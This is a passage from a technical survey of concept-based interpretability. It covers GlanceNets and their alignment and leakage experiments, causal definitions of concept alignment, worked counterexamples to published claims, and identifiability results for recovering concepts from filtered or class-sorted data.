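and the second row gives the same. The score is 1 minus the average entropy, where rows with larger weights count for more, so here it is 0.53. A table with zeros off the diagonal would score 1, and one with 0.5 everywhere would score 0. The measure is harsh near the top of the scale: with two factors, a unit falls from 1 to 0.85 if only about 2 per cent of its weight lies on the wrong factor.

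Because the formula is linear, it cannot fully capture relations that are monotonic but curved. A unit equal to the cube of the size is aligned, but if sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line from that unit explains only 84 per cent of the variation in size. If size and position are also correlated, the formula will use the position unit to explain some of the rest, which lowers the alignment score even though neither unit mixes the two concepts. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues named this as the main drawback of linear DCI and recommended measuring disentanglement and monotonicity separately. The label term adds to the problem because the ideal unit under it, ln(g/(1 − g)), is also a curved function of g.

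The score can also be too high. The shuffled size code above puts all its weight on size, so its row has no entropy, however small that weight is. The formula's poor predictions reveal the problem, so Marconato and colleagues also report explicitness, which measures how well the formula predicts the factors.

### Alignment in the experiments

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on three data sets, giving both the same encoder and training both jointly. Besides dSprites, they used MPI3D, which has over a million rendered images of objects held by a robot arm, and about 127,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA. Of the 40 attributes in CelebA, they kept the ten that bottleneck models fit well, such as eyeglasses and grey hair. They varied the share of training images with concept labels from 1 to 100 per cent, in five steps.

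GlanceNets had the higher alignment score in 13 of the 15 comparisons and similar accuracy on the answers in 14. Their lead in alignment reached 15 per cent on dSprites and was never below 8 per cent on MPI3D. On both data sets, 1 per cent of the labels was enough for very high alignment, though for dSprites that means almost 6,000 labelled images. Alignment was harder on CelebA, where GlanceNets led by almost 8 per cent with all the labels, the two models were comparable with 10 per cent, and neither matched the attributes well with 1 per cent.

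On CelebA, the two kinds of model predicted the attributes equally well, even where their alignment differed. Concept accuracy cannot detect this difference because it measures only how often a unit falls on the right side of a threshold, not what else affects the unit. However, the lead in alignment is on a measure that is very sensitive to small amounts of mixing, and Marconato and colleagues give no averages over repeated runs for dSprites and MPI3D, where results were very stable.

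This comparison did not include unnamed units, because each model had exactly as many units as labelled factors. In a separate test on CelebA, GlanceNets with 10 or 30 additional unnamed units had better alignment, and the one with 30 scored particularly high. That model also used a different penalty, so the extra units may not account for all of its gain.

### The leakage tests

Marconato and colleagues regard leakage as a problem with unfamiliar inputs. When a factor that was fixed during training later begins to vary, the units respond to it in ways that training never corrected. More labels for the other factors do not help, because they contain no examples of the new variation.

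The dSprites test isolates this case. During training, the sprites varied in shape, size and rotation, and every image had labels for all three, but every sprite sat near the centre. Each model had five units: three for the kind of shape, one for size and one for rotation. Marconato and colleagues then froze the encoder and showed it sprites near the upper right or lower left corner. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the five values which corner a sprite was in. No unit was supposed to encode position, so the classifier should have done no better than chance.

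The experimenters measured leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50 per cent. Leakage was 80 per cent for the bottleneck model, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90 per cent. It was 98 per cent for a GlanceNet without the open-set check, so the classifier could identify the corner from the five values almost every time. The complete GlanceNet rejected nearly all of the off-centre sprites. The experimenters substituted a random answer for each rejected image, and leakage became negligible.

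The model designed for alignment leaked more than the ordinary bottleneck until the check was switched on. This is consistent with the definition but shows its limits, because a "size" unit can ignore every variation in position that occurs in training and still respond to a sprite in the corner. The decoder made these images detectable because it had only ever drawn centred shapes, so its copies differed greatly from the originals.

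Marconato and colleagues also repeated the odd-or-even digit test with models trained only on 4s and 5s. Leakage was about 28 per cent for the bottleneck model, 30 per cent for the GlanceNet without the check and 2 per cent for the complete GlanceNet, which rejected about 85 per cent of the images. If the other 15 per cent still leaked at the 30 per cent rate, random answers on the rejected images would be enough to lower the total to about 4.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from not using the concepts on rejected images, and hardly any from concepts with cleaner meanings.

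Declining is often the right response, because a user would rather have no description than a false one. But the check works only if the new input looks different overall. A small unfamiliar object in a busy street may barely change the redrawing error. The check also doesn't help with the cats and dogs, because both species were in the training data.

### Where the assurance comes from

*GlanceNets* contains no theorem about its model, and relies on work by others for its claim that the model guarantees alignment "under suitable assumptions". The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows why a variational autoencoder needs more than unlabelled images, but not that any particular addition is enough.

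*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that a model can recover the factors, within limits, when it observes a second variable u along with each input. This variable, such as a class or a period of time, must change how the factors vary. The factors must be independent for each value of u, and different factor values must produce different inputs, apart from noise. If u controls k quantities for each of n factors, it must take at least nk + 1 sufficiently different values. With unlimited data, a flexible enough encoder and perfect training, the units then recover the factors up to weighted mixtures. Under some further conditions the mixtures disappear, and only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each remain unknown. If a factor has a continuous range and its transformation is continuous and never gives two values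 the same code, the transformation must always rise or always fall, which would give alignment.

In a GlanceNet, the class could serve as u, because each class has its own cluster. But the experiments had too few classes. If the class controls both the mean and the variance of each factor, then k = 2, and the seven units for dSprites would require 15 classes, but the task had two. MPI3D would require 43 and had 10, and CelebA would require 21 and had 4. If the classes differ only in their means, Khemakhem and colleagues show that bell-curve factors can stay mixed however many classes there are. They also withdrew a claim that their proof covers discrete observations, such as black-and-white pixels. Khemakhem and colleagues' own simulations, with five factors and 40 values of u, did meet the conditions. The learned units had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while three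 other kinds of autoencoder failed to recover them.

The case for using few labels is experimental. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Even 100 labels, which covered between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of the data, were enough to pick out well-disentangled models from many trained without labels. Using the labels in training, with the same label term that GlanceNets later adopted, worked better than using them only to choose a model in about 70 per cent of comparisons. Models trained only on the labelled images did worse than those that also learned to redraw the unlabelled ones, which supports adding a decoder. The results held up when the labels were coarse or up to a tenth of them were random. However, all four data sets came with a complete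 list of factors, and the researchers could sample any combination of them. The experiments don't show whether 100 labels would be enough for street photographs, and bounds on the number of labels need different assumptions.

The argument that assumes complete labels and unlimited data applies equally to an ordinary bottleneck model, so it cannot explain why GlanceNets scored higher. The evidence for that advantage comes from the experiments.

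In 2023 Marconato and colleagues listed two major weaknesses of their model. It is designed to match the generative factors, whereas a reader needs it to match their own concepts, and it requires a "moderate but non-trivial number of annotations". To match a reader's concepts, those labels would have to come from that reader. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few from the reader. This saves effort only if the general labels already contain most of what distinguishes that person's concepts. They add that GlanceNets are not sufficient when the concepts influence one another, as the temperature of a piece of metal influences its colour.

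## Random maps from factors to concepts: the causal account of alignment

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues relaxed their definition of alignment so that the concept map α can be random. A "smiling" unit may now vary a little between photographs of the same smile. They also used tools from the study of cause and effect to define what it means for a unit to depend on one factor and not on another, even when the two usually occur together.

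### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness in α comes from the images. Many images share the same factors, so even a deterministic extractor can give different outputs for the same setting g. Let p(C | g) be the resulting distribution of learned concepts. Some extractors, such as variational autoencoders, add randomness of their own.

Whether a unit is aligned depends on which factors are in G, because variation caused by any other factor counts as noise. Suppose the "smiling" unit's value falls in dim light. The unit can still be aligned if G leaves out lighting, but not if G includes it, because the unit then depends on two factors in G.

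### Turning one knob at a time

Correlations between factors make it hard to tell from ordinary data which factor a unit responds to. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, mention objects from a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Suppose that 90 per cent of the cubes are red and 90 per cent of the balls are blue. A unit that responds only to red will be on for 90 per cent of the cubes and 10 per cent of the balls, so it will look like a good cube detector. One could test whether it responds to colour or shape by painting a red cube blue and seeing whether the unit switches off.

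A forced change of this kind is called an intervention. If we observe that an object is a cube, we can infer that it is probably red, but if we intervene to reshape a blue ball into a cube, it stays blue. Suter and colleagues call a set of factors disentangled if changing one has no effect on the others. Shape and colour meet this condition even though the printer makes them correlated.

Marconato and colleagues use interventions to describe how a person could discover what the units mean, a procedure they call name transfer. It is like using a control panel with one knob for each factor and a display of all the units. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which unit moves, and calls that unit "size". In reply to reviewers, they called the procedure "purely hypothetical" and said they didn't expect people to carry it out in full. Alignment is meant to be the mathematical condition under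 which name transfer would succeed.

### The definition

Let G_i be the factor assigned to the named unit C_j. Alignment requires that

C_j = μ_j(G_i, N_j)

where μ_j is a function and N_j is noise. The noise terms must be independent of the factors and of one another. There are two further conditions:

- D1: As long as G_i stays fixed, the distribution of C_j stays the same when someone forces the other factors to new values. Every factor that the person understands must also have at least one unit, and no named unit may follow a factor that the person doesn't understand.
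- D2: Averaged over the noise, C_j always rises or always falls as G_i rises.

Suppose a "size" unit equals 10 × size plus a random error between −8 and 8. A shape of size 2 can give any value from 12 to 28, and one of size 3 any value from 22 to 38, so the smaller shape sometimes gets the higher value. But the averages, 20 and 30, are in the right order. If the error doesn't depend on position or shape, the unit is aligned.

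D2 allows a unit's value to fall as its factor rises, so a unit labelled "red light" that reads 1 only when there is no red light also passes. Someone with access to the knobs would notice the reversal and rename the unit, but someone who trusted the label would be wrong every time. Alignment guarantees that correct names can be found for the units, but not that their current names are correct.

The knobs described so far control the factors G, but the names get their meaning from the person's own concepts H. Marconato and colleagues note that the same definition applies with H in place of G. In their model, however, the image causes both H and C, so changing only what a person thinks of an image can't change C. Turning a "red" knob in H therefore has to mean editing the image until the person would call the object red. One could repaint the object or put it under a red lamp, and a network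 might respond to only one of these changes.

### Why disentanglement is too weak

Suter and colleagues had already proposed a way to measure how well one factor shields a unit from the rest. Fix G_i at some value, let the other factors vary as they normally do, and record what C_j does. Then keep G_i at the same value, force the other factors to a particular setting, and record C_j again. The distance between the two results is the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. Taking the worst setting of the other factors, and then averaging over the values of G_i, gives a quantity called EMPIDA:

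EMPIDA(G_i, C_j) = average over g_i of [largest PIDA over all settings of the other factors]

Suppose that when a pedestrian is present, a "pedestrian" unit outputs "yes" 90 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 10 per cent of the time in fog, and that 1 per cent of scenes are foggy. Without intervention on the weather, the unit outputs "yes" 89.2 per cent of the time when a pedestrian is present. Forcing clear weather raises this rate by 0.8 percentage points, and forcing fog lowers it by 79.2. If PIDA is the difference between the rates with and without intervention, its largest value is about 0.79. Averaging over the weather as it normally occurs would give about 0.016 and hide the failure. If the weather makes no difference when no pedestrian is present, and half of all scenes include a pedestrian, EMPIDA is about 0.4.

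Suter and colleagues compared only the unit's average value, whereas Marconato and colleagues compare its whole distribution, which also detects changes that leave the average the same. For example, a unit might output 0.5 on every image taken by day, and 0 or 1 with equal chance on images taken at night. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the unit's behaviour depends on the time of day.

A representation is disentangled if each unit has some factor for which EMPIDA is zero. Marconato and colleagues prove that, with independent noise, this is equivalent to D1. If C_j depends only on G_i and its own noise, then fixing G_i fixes the distribution of C_j, and forcing the other factors changes nothing. Conversely, if EMPIDA is zero, no setting of the other factors changes the distribution of C_j, so that distribution depends on G_i alone.

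The proof has a small gap because it doesn't check that every factor has a unit. If a person understands both size and shape, but both units follow size, every EMPIDA that matters is zero and D1 still fails.

A unit can also be disentangled and still be useless to a reader. A broken unit that always outputs 0 counts as disentangled because no factor affects it. So does a unit that depends only on size but outputs 1 for medium shapes and 0 for both small and large ones, which makes the smallest shape indistinguishable from the largest. D2 excludes both, along with codes that shuffle the order of the sizes. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a stronger requirement than disentanglement, and as the one that matters for interpretability.

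### A unit that is nearly silent

Two examples, neither of them from Marconato and colleagues, show where the definition is weaker than it looks. For the first, take a yes-or-no concept that holds in half of all images, and a unit that reads "yes" with probability 0.51 when the concept is present and 0.49 when it is absent. Nothing else affects the unit, so it passes D1. Its average rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so it passes D2. But it is barely better than a coin toss. In bits, the information it carries about the concept is

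1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003

where a perfect unit would carry 1. Someone turning the knob back and forth would need about 5,000 images in each position before the difference between the averages was twice its sampling error. After that, name transfer would succeed, and the unit would get the correct name. A user who then read "yes" on a single image would learn almost nothing.

The 2022 definition did not have this problem, because without noise a unit that always rises with its factor determines the factor exactly. Once noise is allowed, alignment needs a separate limit on the noise. Explicitness, which Marconato and colleagues reported alongside their alignment score in 2022, is one way to check that limit.

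### Two units that share a secret

The other example concerns units that pass one at a time but fail together. Let G₁ be 1 if there is a red light, G₂ be 1 if there is a pedestrian, and G₃ be 1 if it is night. Toss a fair coin N, which is 0 or 1, and let

C₁ = 2·G₁ + N  and  C₂ = 2·G₂ + (N xor G₃)

The operation "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If there is a red light and no pedestrian, the two units read as follows:

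| | N = 0 | N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | C₁ = 2, C₂ = 0 | C₁ = 3, C₂ = 1 |
| Night | C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1 | C₁ = 3, C₂ = 0 |

Taken separately, C₁ is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and C₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether it is day or night. Each unit's average rises by 2 when its own factor goes from absent to present. Both units therefore look aligned, and EMPIDA is zero for each. But by day the two values are both even or both odd, while at night one is even and the other odd. The pair therefore determines with certainty whether it is day or night, although no unit is supposed to encode that. The coin flip N could be any detail of the image that isn't in G, such as whether the number of dark pixels is odd.

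The assumption of independent noise excludes this case. If the noise in each unit is independent of the factors and of the noise in the other unit, then

p(C₁, C₂ | g) = p(C₁ | g₁) × p(C₂ | g₂)

and the time of day appears nowhere on the right. In the example, the noise in C₂ is the noise in C₁ with night mixed in.

Complete independence is a strong assumption for a neural network, since all the units usually process the same image through the same layers. A blurred photograph will disturb many of them at once. Shared noise does no harm as long as the combined pattern of noise across the units doesn't depend on any factor, so this is the condition that has to be checked.

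Tests that look at one unit at a time cannot check alignment. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) criticizes several common disentanglement scores for computing a value for each unit and ignoring how the units interact. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) give an example in which a hidden factor is the xor of two units. Neither unit alone contains any information about the factor, so almost all existing scores would treat it as absent. Fitting a weighted sum of the units doesn't help either, because neither unit is correlated with the factor.

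Mahon and colleagues propose a test called neuron knockout. They remove the unit assigned to a factor and train a small network to predict the factor from all the other units. If this network is nearly as accurate as one that sees every unit, the remaining units must together encode the factor. They report finding such spread-out codes in trained models. The same idea works for a factor with no unit of its own. For example, a small network could learn to predict night perfectly from C₁ and C₂ together.

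### Leakage as a failure to separate

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues traced leakage to inputs unlike the training data, and Havasi and colleagues traced it to using soft values for yes-or-no concepts. The 2023 account covers both explanations. It divides G into the factors that the concepts are meant to describe and the excluded factors, G′, and defines leakage as the concepts responding to G′.

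To measure it, choose a label Y that depends only on G′, and train the best possible predictor of Y from C. Compare it with the best predictor that sees no concepts at all and can use only how common each answer is. Leakage Λ is the difference in their average log-probability:

Λ = (best average of log q(Y | X), where q uses only C) − (best average of log r(Y))

The definition sets G′ by intervention because ordinary correlations would otherwise count as leakage. If most pedestrians are out by day, a perfect "pedestrian" unit will predict daylight better than chance even though it doesn't encode daylight. The intervention removes this correlation, so pedestrians are as common at night as by day.

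Marconato and colleagues then prove that leakage lies between two amounts of information:

I(C; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y)

The upper bound holds because the image carries information about Y only through G′. The lower bound is the information that the concepts carry about Y. If the extractor is deterministic, Λ equals the lower bound.

For example, in the test that moved sprites to the corners of the image, two corners were equally common, so Y had 1 bit of entropy and leakage could not exceed 1 bit. Predicting Y from the bottleneck model's concepts was 90 per cent accurate, which requires at least 0.53 bits of leakage. With the GlanceNet without its open-set check, accuracy was 99 per cent, which requires at least 0.92 bits.

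An aligned representation has no leakage. Under D1 and independent noise, the joint distribution of the concepts is the same for every setting of G′, so looking at them can't improve a guess about Y. Checking each concept separately would not be enough to rule out leakage. In the day-and-night example, if Y is the time of day and both times are equally common, no unit leaks by itself, but Λ for the units together is 1 bit, the maximum.

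In the cats-and-dogs example, Marconato and colleagues conclude that a lack of separation causes the leakage, and that soft values are only the means by which it happens. If the concepts "fur" and "tail" were aligned, they would respond to fur and tails and not to the species, however precise their values were. This seems right, and it fits the finding that rounding the values doesn't always stop leakage.

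An extractor can fail D1 even if it has learned as well as possible from perfect labels, because the best estimate of a concept uses any evidence available, including evidence from other factors. In the photographs that cut off an animal's hindquarters, the best estimate for "tail" depended on the species, so the unit's value changes if the species changes while the tail stays fixed.

### An inequality that runs the other way

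One step in this account is wrong. In both the preprint and the published article, Marconato and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality for the claim that I(C; Y) is at least I(C; G′). From this they conclude that leakage can be zero only if the concepts contain no information about the excluded factors. But the inequality gives the opposite:

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; G′)

Y depends only on G′, so C carries information about Y only through G′. C may carry much more information about G′ than about Y.

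A small change to the sprite test gives a counterexample. In this version, the sprites appear in all four corners equally often, and the "size" unit outputs the true size, a whole number, plus 0.5 whenever the sprite is in the upper half. The output shows whether the sprite is high or low, which is 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the corner. If Y is whether the sprite is on the left or the right, the unit gives no information about Y, so I(C; Y) = 0 and Λ = 0, while I(C; G′) = 1.

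The theorem that alignment prevents leakage doesn't use this step, so it stands. But the inference from a test back to the concepts fails, because finding no leakage for one label rules out only the leakage that label would reveal. A stronger test would have the predictor predict all the excluded factors at once, since I(C; Y) and I(C; G′) are equal when Y is G′. That would require labels for every excluded factor, including those nobody has thought of.

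### Concepts that come in groups

D1 can also be stricter than people need. A model might describe an object's position by its distance and direction from the lower left corner of the image, instead of by how far it is across and up. An object 3 cm across and 4 cm up is 5 cm away, at an angle of 53 degrees. If it moves 3 cm to the right, the distance becomes 7.2 cm and the angle 34 degrees. Changing one factor has changed both of the model's units, so both fail D1, even though distance and direction are ordinary ways to say where something is.

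Marconato and colleagues therefore define block-wise alignment, which sorts factors and units into groups and lets each group of units depend on only one group of factors. Factors within a group may be mixed. The definition replaces D2 with the requirement that the average map from factors to units be invertible and "simulatable", meaning that a person can work out what it will do. Block-wise alignment covers distance and direction, the diagonal coordinates that the 2022 definition excluded as a precaution, and a set of yes-or-no units that together encode the kind of shape.

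The account now depends mostly on the word "simulatable", which has no formal definition. Marconato and colleagues give a conformal map as an example of an invertible map that may be too hard to follow, because it preserves angles but can bend and stretch an image in complicated ways. The preprint proposed user studies to settle such cases, and the published article acknowledges that a single definition that takes the user into account is hard to find.

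The choice of groups matters just as much. If size and brightness are in one group, the pair of units that mixed them by a 45-degree rotation satisfies every mathematical condition of block-wise alignment. We can exclude it only by judging that size and brightness don't belong together. That judgement is about how people think, and it can't be derived from any theorem about the data. Marconato and colleagues give a similar warning about grouping the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky.

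### Concepts that influence each other

So far, we have assumed that changing one concept leaves the others unchanged. This fails when one concept causes another, as the temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour. Suppose a model has three units: C₁ for the temperature in degrees Celsius, C₂ for the colour and C₃ for the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

If someone heats the metal from 20 to 600 degrees Celsius, C₁ goes from 20 to 600, C₃ goes from 68 to 1,112, and C₂ changes too because the metal starts to glow. They will expect this if they know what heat does to metal. If they change only the colour, for instance with paint, C₂ changes and the other two units stay the same. If they control both the temperature and the colour, C₂ depends only on the colour they have chosen.

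Marconato and colleagues prove that any block-aligned representation behaves this way. Once the factors in one group are fixed, interventions on the other groups can't affect the units matched to that group. The units need no causal links among themselves, because when the metal changes colour, the image changes and the extractor responds to it.

A person who corrects a concept by hand has no such help. Suppose the temperature unit wrongly reads 20 and an engineer overwrites it with 600. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the colour unit keeps the value the extractor gave it, so if the extractor also misread the glow, the model now describes hot metal as grey. Even if every unit is aligned on average and the correction is right, the other units don't change to match it.

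To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues set a stronger requirement, which they call an aligned causal abstraction. It compares two causal models, one for the person's concepts and one for the machine's, and two ways of working out the effect of a change:

- Raise the temperature in the person's model, work out what happens to the colour, and translate the result into values of the units.
- Translate the change of temperature into a change of C₁, and let the machine's own causal model work out what happens to C₂.

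Both routes must lead to the same distribution for every possible intervention. If the machine's model has no link from temperature to colour, the first route changes C₂ but the second doesn't, so this requirement fails even though the units are aligned.

Predicting the concepts one after another, as Havasi and colleagues do, would link the units. But those links come from correlations in the training data and follow the order of prediction. If the model predicted colour before temperature, correcting the predicted colour of a painted piece of metal could raise its predicted temperature.

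Even when the two routes agree, the concepts' names may be wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a translation between "Latin" and "English" concepts in which both routes agree even though each Latin concept is paired with an English concept of opposite meaning. The structure looks the same whether the names are all right or all consistently wrong. Someone has to choose among the translations that fit, either by fixing one before training or by testing the trained units afterwards and relabelling them.

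### Measuring alignment

Marconato and colleagues recommend replacing linear DCI with a separate measure for each condition. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score, which Suter and colleagues designed as a practical estimate of EMPIDA. Computing it requires no interventions if the factors don't affect one another and every image has labels for all of them. One can then estimate the effect of an intervention by comparing ordinary images that agree on one factor and differ on the rest. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of images. But the images must contain the relevant combinations of factors. If the printer never makes blue cubes, one can't use its output to estimate how a unit responds to them.

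A reviewer asked how practical such measurements were. Marconato and colleagues replied that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of possible settings, but that using coarse values and changing one factor at a time keep that number manageable. Twenty yes-or-no factors have about a million combinations. EMPIDA is based on the worst of them, and a rare combination such as fog at a level crossing may have few images or none.

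Testing D2 requires knowing which unit belongs to which factor, and common scores can match them incorrectly. Mahon and colleagues describe a unit that outputs 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for blue circles and yellow squares. It predicts colour and shape, each with 75 per cent accuracy, so scores that match each factor to its most informative unit may assign both factors to this one. Mahon and colleagues found this problem in a model trained on images of simple 3D shapes, where such scores matched size and colour to the same unit. To fix it, they match all the factors at once and require a different unit for each.

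To measure D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest taking pairs of values of a factor and using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the numbers, to test whether bigger differences in the factor go with bigger differences in the average output. Like linear DCI, this penalises curved relations. Suppose a unit outputs the cube of the size, so that sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1, 8, 27 and 64. The output always rises with size, and the unit satisfies D2 perfectly. But going from 3 to 4 changes the output by 37, while the larger step from 1 to 3 changes it by only 26. Over all six pairs, the rank correlation is about 0.77. The rank correlation between the sizes and the average outputs themselves would be 1, so that seems a better choice.

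Marconato and colleagues found no existing measure suitable for concepts that come in groups or influence each other, which they regard as the most realistic cases.

### Whether alignment is sufficient or necessary

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment is enough for understanding. A person who is distracted, confused or given too much information may misread an explanation even if its concepts are perfectly aligned. How a system presents its concepts matters about as much as what they contain. An aligned concept can also be wrong almost half the time, as with the nearly silent unit.

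They also don't think perfect alignment is necessary. People often understand one another without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so a small mismatch between a person and a model may do little harm. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the use. Alignment matters only for the concepts and concept values that appear in explanations. In a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones, "red" needs to have its human meaning, but "blue" may never be needed. This is sensible, though it means the guarantee covers only the concepts and values used for apples. If the same extractor is later used to sort plums, someone has to check "blue" first.

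More basically, one reviewer asked how anyone could verify that a model is aligned with a person's concepts, since we usually have no access to them. Marconato and colleagues answered that people can label examples, which is expensive but unavoidable, and that a model could request labels when it is uncertain about a concept. The reviewer accepted the article but still thought the claim that the mathematics captures part of human subjectivity was rather strong. Both seem to have a point. The framework includes H, which most theories of learned concepts leave out, but all its information about H has to come from labels.

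Alignment also differs from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model does. The difference matters most for methods that explain a network with no named units. TCAV, for instance, uses labelled examples to find a direction in the network's internal state for each concept. The concept it reports as "bone spur" could match a doctor's use of the term exactly while the network bases its grade on something else, so the explanation would be aligned but unfaithful. A list of the network's raw internal values would be faithful, but unreadable.

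Aligned internal units would also greatly reduce the labelling such methods need. A network's internal state may contain all the information about some yes-or-no concepts, but in a scrambled form. Marconato and colleagues point out that unscrambling it may take one labelled example for every combination of the concepts. If each concept already has its own unit, changing each concept once is enough to find the unit that changes with it. For 20 concepts, that means 20 changes instead of up to about a million examples.

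## Varied data: recovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

A model with a separate unit for each concept needs few labels, but Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images from a single source are not enough to produce one. Several groups have therefore used data from different situations, in which the concepts vary in different ways. They recover the units from these data first and name them afterwards.

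### Filtering images by concept

Suppose someone picks out the dark red objects in a large collection of photographs, then starts again and picks out the large objects. In 2024, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues proved in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* that enough such selections can determine the chosen concepts without determining everything else about the images.

They assume that each image comes from a list of hidden numbers, G. The function that turns G into an image may be very complicated, as long as it is differentiable and never turns two lists into the same image. G may have any distribution with a density. A concept is a direction in the space of these numbers, which means that its value H is a weighted sum of them. A person who looks for objects with redness b judges imprecisely, so she keeps each image with a probability proportional to

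exp(−(H − b)² / 2σ²)

This is a bell curve around b, and σ measures how imprecise her judgement is.

The proof compares each selection with the original collection. How much more common an image is in the selection depends only on the chance that she kept it, so the unknown distribution of G cancels out. The logarithm of this ratio is −(H − b)²/2σ² plus a constant, and a network can estimate it by learning to tell the two data sets apart. With one selection, an image slightly redder than b looks the same as one that is less red by the same amount. A second selection, around a different value, settles the matter. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes the squares and leaves

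(b₁ − b₂) × H / σ² + constant

which is redness itself, apart from its scale and zero point.

One concept therefore needs two selections and the original collection. Typically, n concepts need n + 1 selections, or n + 2 data sets in all. For redness and size, she could select once by redness, once by size, and once by both at new values. If G contains 1,000 numbers but only five concepts matter, seven data sets are enough, whereas methods that recover every factor by intervening on it need about 1,000. A proof like that of Khemakhem and colleagues would need eleven data sets.

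For any two concepts, she must also have selected at least once by the first without the second, and at least once by the second without the first. If all the red objects she sees are large and all the large ones are red, no method can tell the two concepts apart. Even when the theorem applies, it does not determine the units' order, scale, zero point or direction, so the value of a unit for redness may fall as redness rises. It also does not determine any part of G that has no bearing on the chosen concepts, which is why so few data sets are enough.

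The linearity assumption is weaker than it sounds, because the function from G to images is almost unrestricted, so one can often choose G to make the concepts linear. The bell curve assumption is harder to accept. Someone who wants large objects will probably keep everything above a certain size, and a bell curve around one size describes that badly. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other curves but have not proved them.

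On artificial data with two to four concepts, the mean correlation coefficient between units and true concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98. The hardest case, with four concepts among eight hidden numbers, scored 0.87. Joshi and colleagues found that units that mix concepts can score 0.97, so these results fit the theorem but don't confirm that each unit follows a single concept.

Rajendran and colleagues also looked at two versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red flower" works somewhat like a filter, so the training data resemble those in the theorem. Using images of simple 3D objects, they fitted a direction in CLIP's internal space for each known property, then tested the directions on new images. Images of cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids each clustered around a different value. The values from the two versions were also roughly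 linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. But they used labels to fit the directions, so the experiment shows that such directions exist in CLIP, not that they could be found from filtered data alone. They add that their theory does not explain CLIP, whose training objective differs from theirs.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a second version of the work, studies the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open language model. It assumes that the model already represents truthfulness as a direction. To find that direction, one subtracts the model's internal state for a false answer from its state for a true answer to the same question, then averages over many questions. Other differences between the answers should cancel out. Adding this direction to the model's internal state while it runs, an existing technique, raised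 accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 25.7 to 28.8 per cent. A new variant, which gives more weight to questions similar to the current one, reached 29.5 per cent but changed the model's other outputs more. A random direction gave 25.8 per cent. The gains are small, the model is now old, and a direction can improve answers without being what people mean by truth. Squires (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, examines what guarantees are possible for concepts that tools such as sparse autoencoders extract from a trained network without labels.

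### Comparing classes

Images sorted into classes, such as kinds of animal, are more common than collections filtered by concept. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* shows how differences between classes can identify the concepts without assuming normal distributions or linearity. In its opening example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but a shark is a predator with a sleek body, while a turtle has a shell.

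The main condition, called structural diversity, is about which classes have which concepts. The paper states it in terms of sets of classes, but it comes down to a rule about pairs: for any two concepts, some class must have the first without the second, and some class must have the second without the first. This is the rule that Rajendran and colleagues apply to selections. Sharks and turtles alone break it, and three more animals are enough to repair it:

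| | Predator | Sleek body | Ocean | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | yes | |
| Sea turtle | | | yes | yes |
| Wolf | yes | | | |
| Plant-eating river fish | | yes | | |
| Tortoise | | | | yes |

In the first two rows, "predator" and "sleek body" always occur together, and every predator lives in the ocean. With all five rows, each concept in every pair appears at least once without the other. Given unlimited data and some further assumptions, each unit is then an invertible function of a single concept. Properties that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, end up in a separate group, where they may stay mixed with one another unless further conditions hold on which pixels each one affects.

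A few classes can satisfy the rule for many concepts. The rule means that the set of classes with one concept never lies entirely inside the set of classes with another. Ten classes allow up to 252 such sets, so as far as this condition goes, they could separate 252 concepts. Older theorems require 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, which is 505 classes for 252 concepts.

If the rule holds for only some pairs, part of the guarantee still applies. With data on only sharks and turtles, the "shell" unit will not respond to any of the shark's concepts. The units for "predator" and "sleek body" will not respond to shells or the ocean, but they may be mixtures of each other. The guarantee doesn't cover the "ocean" unit. The paper's example of failure is a set of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry. Comparing breeds can't separate those two concepts, so separating them would require assumptions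 such as linearity.

Some of the further assumptions are stronger than they look. The concepts must be independent of one another within each class. The researchers argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related across animals but not among birds. Such independence is less plausible for height and weight, because taller Labradors are usually heavier. The concepts must also vary continuously, so "shell" has to mean something like how much shell is visible, and the theorem does not cover yes-or-no concepts such as "pedestrian". The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class, which treats being a shark as a matter of degree. Finally, the learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one does, which training encourages by penalising links.

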